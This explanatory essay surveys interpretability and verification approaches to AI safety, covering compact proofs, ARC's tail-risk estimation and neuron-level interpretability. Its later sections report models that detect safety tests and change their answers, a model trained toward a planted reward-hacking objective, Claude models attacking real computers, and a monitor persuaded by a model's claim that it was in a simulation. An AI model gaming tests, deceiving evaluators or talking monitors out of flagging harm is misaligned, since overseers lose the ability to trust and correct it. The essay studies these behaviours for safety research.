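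Verifiers can also check circuits. Hadad and colleagues paired a circuit with the full network, gave both the same input and used a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs over a whole region of inputs. On image classifiers, this produced circuits that provably agree with the network throughout the region. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped agreeing with the network after very small changes to the input.

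### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verifiers use a network's weights and architecture but no explanation of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation would shorten proofs of a network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check one by one, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average.

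These networks have a single attention head. Its attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so 52 gets about 12 times as much attention as 50. The head then copies what it attends to, which is mostly the largest number.

A proof in this method consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes any set of weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a minimum accuracy for it. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program carries out. Wherever the explanation of the network leaves something out, the program has to assume the worst case.

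They wrote 102 versions, which rely on the explanation to different degrees:

| Type of proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining two uncertain quantities | About 2 million | 34.9% |
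| A variant with cruder limits on small errors | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

The 95.3 per cent proof relies on the fact that these small transformers are right about four numbers if they are right about certain simpler sequences made from them, each containing at most three different values. The program therefore checks combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, at most 64<sup>3</sup> (262,144) in all. This takes about four million times less work than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points below the accuracy found that way.

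Better explanations also gave tighter bounds. One group of proofs relies on the approximation that the head's attention depends only on the size of each number. Networks that fit this approximation more closely had higher proven accuracy, with proofs of the same length.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. For safety, however, even the 95.3 per cent bound leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. Gross and colleagues point out that the method works for any formally specified measure of performance, so it could bound a rate of harm, though that bound would need to be far tighter.

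In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had disagreed about how these networks do this. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and turned their own account into a proof.

Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. Because the copy is symmetric, a single run gives the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest score for every input. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. On any input where the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

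The researchers trained 100 networks. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, and it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It proved nothing for about half of the networks, and the researchers found that many of these did not work as the explanation described. A proof based on one of the earlier accounts gave a lower bound of zero on accuracy for every network.

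A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because a badly wrong explanation would be very unlikely to produce one. A bound of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation. The earlier account included correct observations, and someone might have found a better way to turn them into a proof.

### Where noise defeats the proofs

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. A network never follows its ideal algorithm exactly. The deviations are often small and look like noise, but a proof can't assume they will cancel out.

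Suppose the right answer scores 5 higher than the next-best answer, and 100 small deviations each raise or lower that margin by 0.1. If their directions are random, the total change is typically about 1, and the network will almost never make a mistake. But if they all lower the margin, it falls by 10. A proof that has to allow for this case can't show that the network is right, even though it nearly always is.

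The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The attention calculation in the small transformers multiplies four matrices. Gross and colleagues simplified each one and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. This gave a limit on the error that was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proven accuracy fell to almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in practice.

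Yip and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with modular addition. They had explained a layer of neurons as a set of thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. The actual error was between 3 and 5 per cent, but they could only prove upper bounds of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues saw this but had no quick way to calculate how much it reduced the total error.

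These networks have one layer and do one task, whereas a frontier model has many layers and researchers can't explain most of what it does. A proof of this kind for a frontier model would have to assume the worst case for almost every part of the model. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to accept guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case errors.

### The case for provable safety

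Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that only proof can guarantee that highly capable AI is safe. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs take little computation to check even when they are hard to find, so people could accept one from a machine they don't trust.

In their plan, powerful software would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware would not run software without one. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. If the design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones all required proofs of safety, the attack could fail at any of these points.

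Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of this software to be ordinary programs rather than neural networks, which they consider "far too messy" to verify easily. Networks would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, and AI would turn these into programs, partly through automated interpretability. This conversion would require much more complete explanations than anyone has produced for a large network. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that capable networks mostly learn arbitrary detail, the programs would also be enormous.

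They divide the work into finding the algorithms, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they thought generating the code and the proof would be the hard parts, but AI has since become much better at both. In the 2026 verification competition, for example, the developers of the second-place tool had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

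Better theorem provers don't help people decide what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, and leaving requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. But a computer can meet even the credentials requirement and still let in an attacker who has persuaded an employee to give away a password.

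Harm is much harder to specify. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes in an overview of its work that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, a problem people have struggled with for years and perhaps millennia. A formal definition of harm would also need a formal model of the world. To prove that a molecule is safe for people, someone would have to model what it does in the human body, and the proof would be no more reliable than that model.

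This objection applies strongly to a general proof of safety but only weakly to narrower proofs. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined in 2026, Claude models attacked real computers because a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Trying to prove that the test machines had no route to the internet would have exposed the mistake, without requiring a definition of harm or any understanding of the models.

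### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC hopes to use estimates instead of proofs, though later arguments may overturn them. Christiano and colleagues point out that mathematicians can confidently estimate how many primes lie in a range of large whole numbers even when they may be unable to prove the estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this approach to an imaginary AI system that suggests engineering projects. Let *M*(*x*) be the action it suggests for a request *x*, and let *C* be a detector that returns 1 if an action would cause a catastrophe and 0 if not. The goal is to estimate

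P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1)

for requests drawn from a chosen distribution, and then to train the system to make this probability smaller. ARC counts a behaviour as catastrophic only if it must never happen. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not.

Developers usually reduce such risks through adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause harm and the developers train the model to handle them safely. This works only for inputs that the red team finds. ARC proposes treating the red team as a random process and estimating its chance of ever finding a harmful input, even if it has found none so far.

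Researchers could use the network's structure to estimate rates of catastrophe far too low for testing to measure. If a catastrophe requires several independent features to be active at once, they could multiply the probabilities of those features, as with the three one-in-a-million conditions.

ARC is particularly concerned about a system that behaves well in training so that it can cause harm later. Such a system has to judge whether each situation is a test, and it will probably get this wrong occasionally. These mistakes may be too rare for any red team to see, but they would still make a catastrophe far more likely than with a harmless system, which is very unlikely to carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. A rough estimate of the probability of a catastrophe could therefore be enough to tell the two apart.

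One obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the detector. ARC's default idea is to use a weaker, trusted AI system. It would be given more time, and could question the stronger system, run experiments and flag anything it could not explain. The estimate would still be useful if the detector had even a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action. But if the stronger system could find catastrophic actions that the detector would never recognise, it could be dangerous and still get a low estimate. False alarms could also make it hard to tell a dangerous system from a harmless one.

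A detector has to recognise harm but not necessarily define it, so ARC's problem is somewhat easier than Tegmark and Omohundro's. ARC thinks it is less likely to fail at recognising harm than at the estimation, and has therefore given recognition little attention.

The other obstacle is that the inputs in real use may differ from those in the chosen distribution. For example, a system might behave dangerously only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone may solve one day. If the developers can't produce the solution, their distribution may assign almost no probability to inputs containing it. They could widen the distribution to include every possible input, but nearly all of those would be gibberish, so the estimate would reveal little about realistic dangers. ARC hopes to model future inputs as accurately as the AI system itself can, but it has no method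 for this.

The estimation is also unsolved, since the Alignment Research Center's accurate mechanistic estimates are mostly for networks with random weights. Its researchers describe a simple case where any method that models one layer at a time fails. One layer works out a complicated yes-or-no answer about the input. The next layer works out the same answer again and checks that the two agree, which they always do. A method that can't follow the calculation will treat the two answers as independent coin flips and put the chance of agreement at 50 per cent.

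No efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every network. A network might misbehave only on inputs that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. If each condition involves three true-or-false variables and rules out one of their eight combinations, a random input satisfies any one condition with probability 7/8. For 100 conditions that share no variables, the chance of satisfying them all is (7/8)<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 630,000. This is also a sensible estimate if the conditions share variables but were picked at random. It could be badly wrong if training selected conditions that are easy to satisfy together. ARC therefore wants to collect information during training about how the network came to have its weights.

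If an estimator has blind spots, training against its estimates may also produce a system whose dangerous behaviour falls within them. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants an estimator that stays reliable when systems are trained against it, but has not yet built one.

### Looking for a planted objective

Auditing has the more modest aim of finding a problem if there is one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well auditing works by planting a problem in a language model. They trained it to give answers that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would rate highly, even when those answers were worse for users. The training data included documents about invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

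Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective when they have enough access. But the training data contained documents that described the biases, and there might be no such documents for an objective that emerged by accident. Teams in an exercise like this also have good reason to expect to find something.

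A successful audit can settle the matter, because a team that thinks it has found an objective can predict new behaviour and check whether it occurs. A failed audit is harder to interpret. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it three times out of four. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.25) ÷ (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7 per cent

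If the audit would find such an objective only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists to just about 9 per cent. Planted objectives can help researchers estimate how often audits succeed, but nobody knows whether real hidden objectives are equally easy to find.

### What developers offer in place of proof

Developers release frontier models without a proof of safety. They publish system cards, which report how a model performed in tests before release. Some also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2026, both still depend mainly on tests of behaviour, judgements about what the model can do, and safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access, supplemented by evidence from inside the model.

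A safety case can combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose tests suggest that a model attempts something harmful at most 3 times in 10,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in a hundred. If the two kinds of failure are independent, harmful attempts get through at most 3 times in a million.

They may not be independent. For example, the monitor that would have missed Claude Mythos 5's harmful software package accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulated environment. If the model has a persuasive excuse for the attempts that matter most, the monitor may miss far more than one in a hundred of them.

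## How far frontier models are from passing each test

The largest trained network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Some open language models have more than a trillion, over 30 billion times as many. Counting weights exaggerates the gap somewhat, because regular networks, such as the one that adds using rotations, are easier to explain than irregular ones. But no explanation of a language model of any size comes close to accounting for all of the model's performance, which is ARC's standard.

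The best recent news for the prediction test came in late 2026, when several researchers reported that individual neurons in large language models are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed.

### Neurons that people can read

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata helped describe the neurons of InceptionV1 in 2020 and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

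The people who first studied the image classifier InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things into each neuron.

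Some neurons respond to strange mixtures of inputs, but Cammarata thinks most of these mixtures developed in steps that each made sense. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Neurons in current language models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons in earlier examples. Each one computes two weighted sums of the values it reads, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*. Its activation is

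SiLU(*g*) × *u*

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that stays close to zero when *g* is well below zero. The neuron multiplies a fixed direction by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of values that every layer reads and updates. If *g* is 2 and *u* is −3, the activation is about −5.3, so the neuron adds its direction in reverse. If *g* is −4 instead, the activation is only about 0.2. A neuron can therefore do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

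He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though in a different model and with cruder tools.

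The 90 per cent figure is rough. Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and what the auditor considers "one thing". Qwen3-32B also has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so even 3 per cent of its poles is nearly 100,000.

Other groups have found much the same. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions of a model's activity based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. The team, which included researchers from the nonprofit lab Transluce, used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

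*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports Goodfire's measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations to zero on every run, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

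AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random ones, and was right 95 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces.

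*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

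Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the Jacobian lens, which averages the effects of small changes at an intermediate layer over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, so individual readings may be wrong. Still, three groups have reached similar conclusions with different methods, so most neurons in these models probably have a function that people can describe, at least when they are strongly active.

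### Why a labelled model is still hard to predict

Correctly labelling each neuron isn't enough to pass the prediction test, because the labels don't determine the network's output. In the small "exclusive or" network, we could correctly label the first hidden neuron "sum of the inputs" and the second "sum above 1". If the network subtracted the second neuron's value once instead of twice, both labels would still be correct, but inputs of 1 and 1 would give 1 instead of 0, and the network would compute ordinary "or".

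Large models have far more connections than neurons. Twenty-word labels for both poles of every neuron in Qwen3-32B would take up about 400 megabytes, whereas the weights take up about 66 gigabytes. Some of the information in the weights may be redundant, but somebody would have to show that the labels leave out nothing important.

The 95 per cent accuracy would also be less impressive in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one passage in 1,000, and its description gives the wrong answer for 5 per cent of passages, whether or not they activate the neuron. In 100,000 passages, the description will correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 of the others, so fewer than one in fifty flagged passages will activate it.

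The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average, so the loss on some words can have risen far more. The loss for a single word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the average loss was 2, it rose by 0.058. That could happen if the model gave every correct word about 6 per cent less probability, or if it predicted 99 words in 100 exactly as before and gave the hundredth about 1/330 of its earlier probability.

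This problem gets worse as models improve. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* compares destroying 95 per cent of the circuits in GPT-2 and in the much larger GPT-4. GPT-2's output might change a lot, but the remaining 5 per cent of GPT-4 might be enough to get most common words roughly right. An explanation that preserves a frontier model's average performance could therefore leave out most of what distinguishes it from weaker models.

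Larger models also use more neurons at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token, or word piece, to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The study covered 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

| Model family | Weights in smallest and largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
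|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Explaining a single token in the largest Gemma model would require considering 286,000 neurons, which form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but the labels don't show which ones do.

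The same study suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the model sorts the text before sending it to them. In two such models, sorting the text with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the sorting depends much less on which token is being sorted.

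Models with clear neurons may also have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to store overlapping features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. In Qwen3-32B, about 1.6 million neurons add to a residual stream that holds only 5,120 values at each position in the text. Someone who understood every neuron would still have to work out how later layers separate these contributions. They would also have to explain the attention heads, which these neuron studies do not label and which performed most of the computation in the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John".

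### Ninety per cent or 0.01 per cent

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports three sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

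Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because Cammarata counts poles with one main job, whereas Hilton is judging how much of the model's computation anyone understands. Nobody has defined a unit for measuring that, so his figure just means "almost none". It fits ARC's experience with its 432-weight network, where knowing what several neurons do was not enough to deduce the network's accuracy.

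Potts's criticism is somewhat weaker than it was in October, because Goodfire and Anthropic have since published measurements. Nanda's still seems fair. With legible neurons, researchers wouldn't have to train a second network before starting, and they could form hypotheses about circuits more easily. But they would still have to work out how the parts produce the behaviour of the whole network. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

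testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that matter most. testingthewaters also regrets that outsiders have no idea whether these techniques work on the leading companies' own models, whose architectures are secret, but expects some of the work to carry over.

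### Errors in tasks thousands of words long

For the error test, the most detailed evidence from a production model is still Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so the rate for ordinary use could be quite different. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

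The graphs also took a lot of work. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per token, a 10,000-token answer would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. AI agents can now do much of this work, but a complete set of graphs would still not explain the answer.

Each graph treats the preceding text as given, including text the model wrote itself, so it can correctly explain a word without explaining the decision behind it. Suppose an AI agent reads a customer's complaint, writes several pages of reasoning and then issues a refund it should have refused. A graph for the word "refund" in the final command might lead back to the sentence "I will issue the refund" a few lines earlier. But the model may have made the decision thousands of words before that, when it misread a date, and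 a researcher would have to know where to look.

The graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns, so they can't show why it used one earlier passage in a long task and not another. They are therefore weakest at explaining how one step of the task leads to the next.

Small errors also compound. An explanation that predicted each token with 99.9 per cent accuracy would predict 1,000 tokens in a row only about 37 per cent of the time, and 10,000 in a row less than once in 20,000 attempts. The test need not be this strict, since many wordings lead to the same action. But an explanation that ignores wording has to use broader terms, such as the agent's plan or its reading of the rules, and nobody has shown how to derive these reliably from the features behind single tokens.

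A model's words are chosen partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different plan. An agent also receives web pages, error messages and replies from people, which its weights don't determine. A chain of graphs covers only one run of a task, but to explain why a model often makes a certain mistake, researchers would have to cover many possible runs.

The serious failures of 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5's attack through PyPI, developed over long series of actions like these. Editing the record and running the model again, as Anthropic did, can identify what influenced the model. But this method only works once there is a failure to investigate, and passing the error test requires predicting which tasks will go wrong.

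### Safety tests that models recognise

Developers of frontier models have no proof of safety, so they rely heavily on behavioural tests. These tests are becoming weaker evidence because newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and change their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use.

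If a model can recognise tests, their results could be much weaker evidence of safety. When 10,000 tests produce no harmful answer, the usual statistical upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 in 10,000. But suppose the model identifies 95 per cent of them as likely tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 500 then show how it behaves the rest of the time, and they limit the rate of harm to about 3 in 500, or 0.6 per cent, which is 20 times higher. Even this limit assumes that those 500 tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if they are the ones that happened to contain no clues that they were tests.

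This is the pessimistic case. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, and a model that always suspected a test, even in real use, would behave the same way in both settings. Evaluators usually can't tell which case they are in. They can make tests more realistic, for example by removing inconsistencies in the simulated tools and data, but a more capable model will be better at noticing any that remain.

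Reading a model's written reasoning, one way to check its motives, is also becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

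Evidence from inside a model can reveal things that behavioural tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined open models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the "unlearning" methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although the models scored worse on cybersecurity questions and so seemed safer. Examining individual neurons helped to show how the methods hid the knowledge. It also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

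However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches. Either kind of detector can catch many problems, but a clean result doesn't establish the upper limit on missed problems that the safety test requires.

In their November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues say that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that deceives its developers. But they also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. In announcing the survey, the University of Oxford added that understanding how models work does not by itself solve AI safety.

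The survey proposes judging an explanation of a behaviour by how accurately it identifies the underlying processes, how completely it explains the behaviour, and whether its findings are consistent, verifiable and easy to understand. Goodfire's neuron descriptions are easy to understand and do fairly well on verification. They do worst on completeness, which matters most for safety because the harmful behaviour may lie in whatever the explanation omits.

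### Obstacles of scale and obstacles of principle

More computing power and labour could remove some of these obstacles. Labelling millions of neurons by hand was impractical, but Goodfire's agents can now run the experiments and write the descriptions. Agents could also draw attribution graphs for every token of a long answer, or search for the pairs of neurons that interact. Outsiders could study the leading companies' models if the companies gave them access. All of this would be difficult, but the methods already exist at least in part.

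Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. One is that a method can produce convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

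Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even tests that interfere with the network, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Chance findings are more likely in large models because there are more components to check. If a researcher checks 1.6 million neurons for a connection with some behaviour, using a threshold that an unrelated neuron passes one time in 1,000, about 1,600 unrelated neurons will pass.

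Careful statistics can deal with much of this. The paper recommends treating an explanation as an estimate with a margin of error and testing it against explicit alternatives, such as a random network. A harder problem is identifiability, or whether the available evidence could ever single out one explanation. If two explanations fit the results of every experiment researchers can run equally well, more data of the same kind will not separate them. This happened with one tiny "exclusive or" network, where tens of thousands of explanations fitted even though researchers could test every possible circuit.

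More computing power would also do little to overcome some obstacles to passing the safety test. It can't define harm or reveal inputs that don't exist yet, and for some networks, worst-case proofs become harder much faster than the networks grow.

Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that a capable network has any short description is harder to classify. Each neuron appears to have a short description in the new results, but twenty words for each pole of every neuron in Qwen3-32B would come to about 66 million words, before any account of how the neurons work together. Cammarata's examples also include a neuron for the *Titanic* and another for Donald Trump, and Lillicrap and Kording expected knowledge of that kind to resist compression.

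## Whether these are the right tests

No frontier model comes close to passing the three tests, but that is only a problem if the tests measure something worth having. They may be too easy, if someone could pass them without understanding the network, or too hard, if people can understand a system without being able to predict it. Even if the tests capture understanding, the people responsible for making AI safe might manage with less, as two of the leading interpretability teams now hope to.

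### Passing without understanding

Suppose engineers train a small, fast network to forecast a large network's outputs, and the forecasts are right 99.9 per cent of the time. The engineers can now predict the large network's behaviour without running it, so on a literal reading they pass the prediction test. They also partly pass the error test, because the forecaster copies most of the large network's mistakes and so shows where they happen. But they can't explain why the mistakes happen, because they don't understand either network.

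The forecaster is little help with the safety test. Suppose the large network does something harmful on one input in a million. The forecaster is wrong on a thousand inputs in every million, so it could miss every harmful one with no change in its overall accuracy. The engineers would also have to look for harmful forecasts by sampling inputs, which has the same limits as testing the large network directly.

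A complete table of inputs and outputs does better. The addition network, for example, has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can record its answer to each one. Anyone with the table can look up an answer, find every mistake by comparing the answers with the right ones, and check whether a forbidden answer ever appears. The table passes the prediction and safety tests perfectly and fails only the part of the error test that requires explaining why mistakes happen, even though it doesn't show that the network adds angles.

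One way to exclude tables is to limit the length of an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires explanations to be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the network's weights. This rules out a table for a language model, which has far too many possible prompts, but not for the addition network. Each answer in that table is one of 113 values and fits in 7 bits, so the whole table takes up about 11 kilobytes. The network's 225,000 weights, at four bytes each, take up about 900 kilobytes.

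The table scores worse under ARC's surprise accounting. A network that guessed at random would get a given sum right one time in 113, so each right answer that the table merely lists counts as about 6.8 bits of surprise. The whole table therefore has about 87,000 bits, and another explanation improves on it only if its total is lower.

A computer can also prove a network safe by brute force. Running one of Gross and colleagues' small transformers on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how often it picks the largest number. The same run could prove that a forbidden output never occurs. Someone who only wanted to know whether the network was safe could reasonably stop there. But changing any weight invalidates the proof, and the computer has to run all 16.8 million inputs again. Someone who knew that the network works by attending most to the largest number could at least say which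 changes were likely to matter.

| Case | Prediction test | Error test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network that forecasts another | Passes for most inputs | Shows where, not why | Fails |
| A complete table of answers | Passes | Shows where, not why | Passes |
| A brute-force proof that an output never occurs | Rules out one output | Fails | Passes |

Few people would call any of these understanding, because none of them gives a reason for the behaviour. A reason lets people draw conclusions about unrecorded cases, including altered versions of the network. For example, the answers 17 and 25 are almost in the same place on the addition network's circle with frequency 14. Someone who knows about the circles can conclude that a network left with only that frequency would easily confuse answers eight apart, even though the table has no row for that network.

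The tests therefore work better if a single explanation has to pass all three and also predict what happens when someone changes the network. Researchers already check explanations this way by deleting or swapping parts of the network. The compact-proofs approach excludes brute force differently, by favouring proofs that take little computation.

### Understanding without prediction

People often say they understand systems that they can't predict. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any error in the starting number also doubles at every step. Someone who knows the starting number to within a millionth will have no idea what the number is after 20 steps, because 2<sup>20</sup> is more than a million.

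They still understand the rule completely. They can explain why their predictions fail and how soon, and they know that each extra decimal place in the starting number lets them predict only three or four more steps. They can also predict that the average over many steps will approach 1/2 for almost any starting number.

Weather forecasters are in a similar position. They know the physics of air, but small errors in their measurements grow until a forecast for a particular day is useless. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Forecasters can still explain storms and safely predict that July in London will be warmer than January.

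This suggests that the strictest version of the prediction test is too strict, because someone can understand a network without being able to predict every individual output. Predicting averages and general patterns is a fairer test. An explanation should also show which outputs it can't be used to predict, and why.

Researchers have less of an excuse than weather forecasters for failed predictions, though. Forecasters fail partly because they can't measure the air exactly, whereas researchers know a network's every weight and input and can repeat a run as often as they like. Chaos still matters for networks because any explanation that simplifies a network introduces small errors, and these could grow as measurement errors do. If one different word early in a long task can lead an AI agent to a different plan, even a very good simplified account may fail to predict the plan. But researchers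 who blame chaos for a failed prediction should have to measure how quickly small changes grow in that network, because otherwise they could use chaos to excuse any failure to understand it.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists economies, snowflakes and human evolution among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. People understand neural networks in the same way. That level of understanding is enough for snowflakes, since nobody depends on the shape of a particular one, but people do depend on exactly how a language model will respond to a dangerous request.

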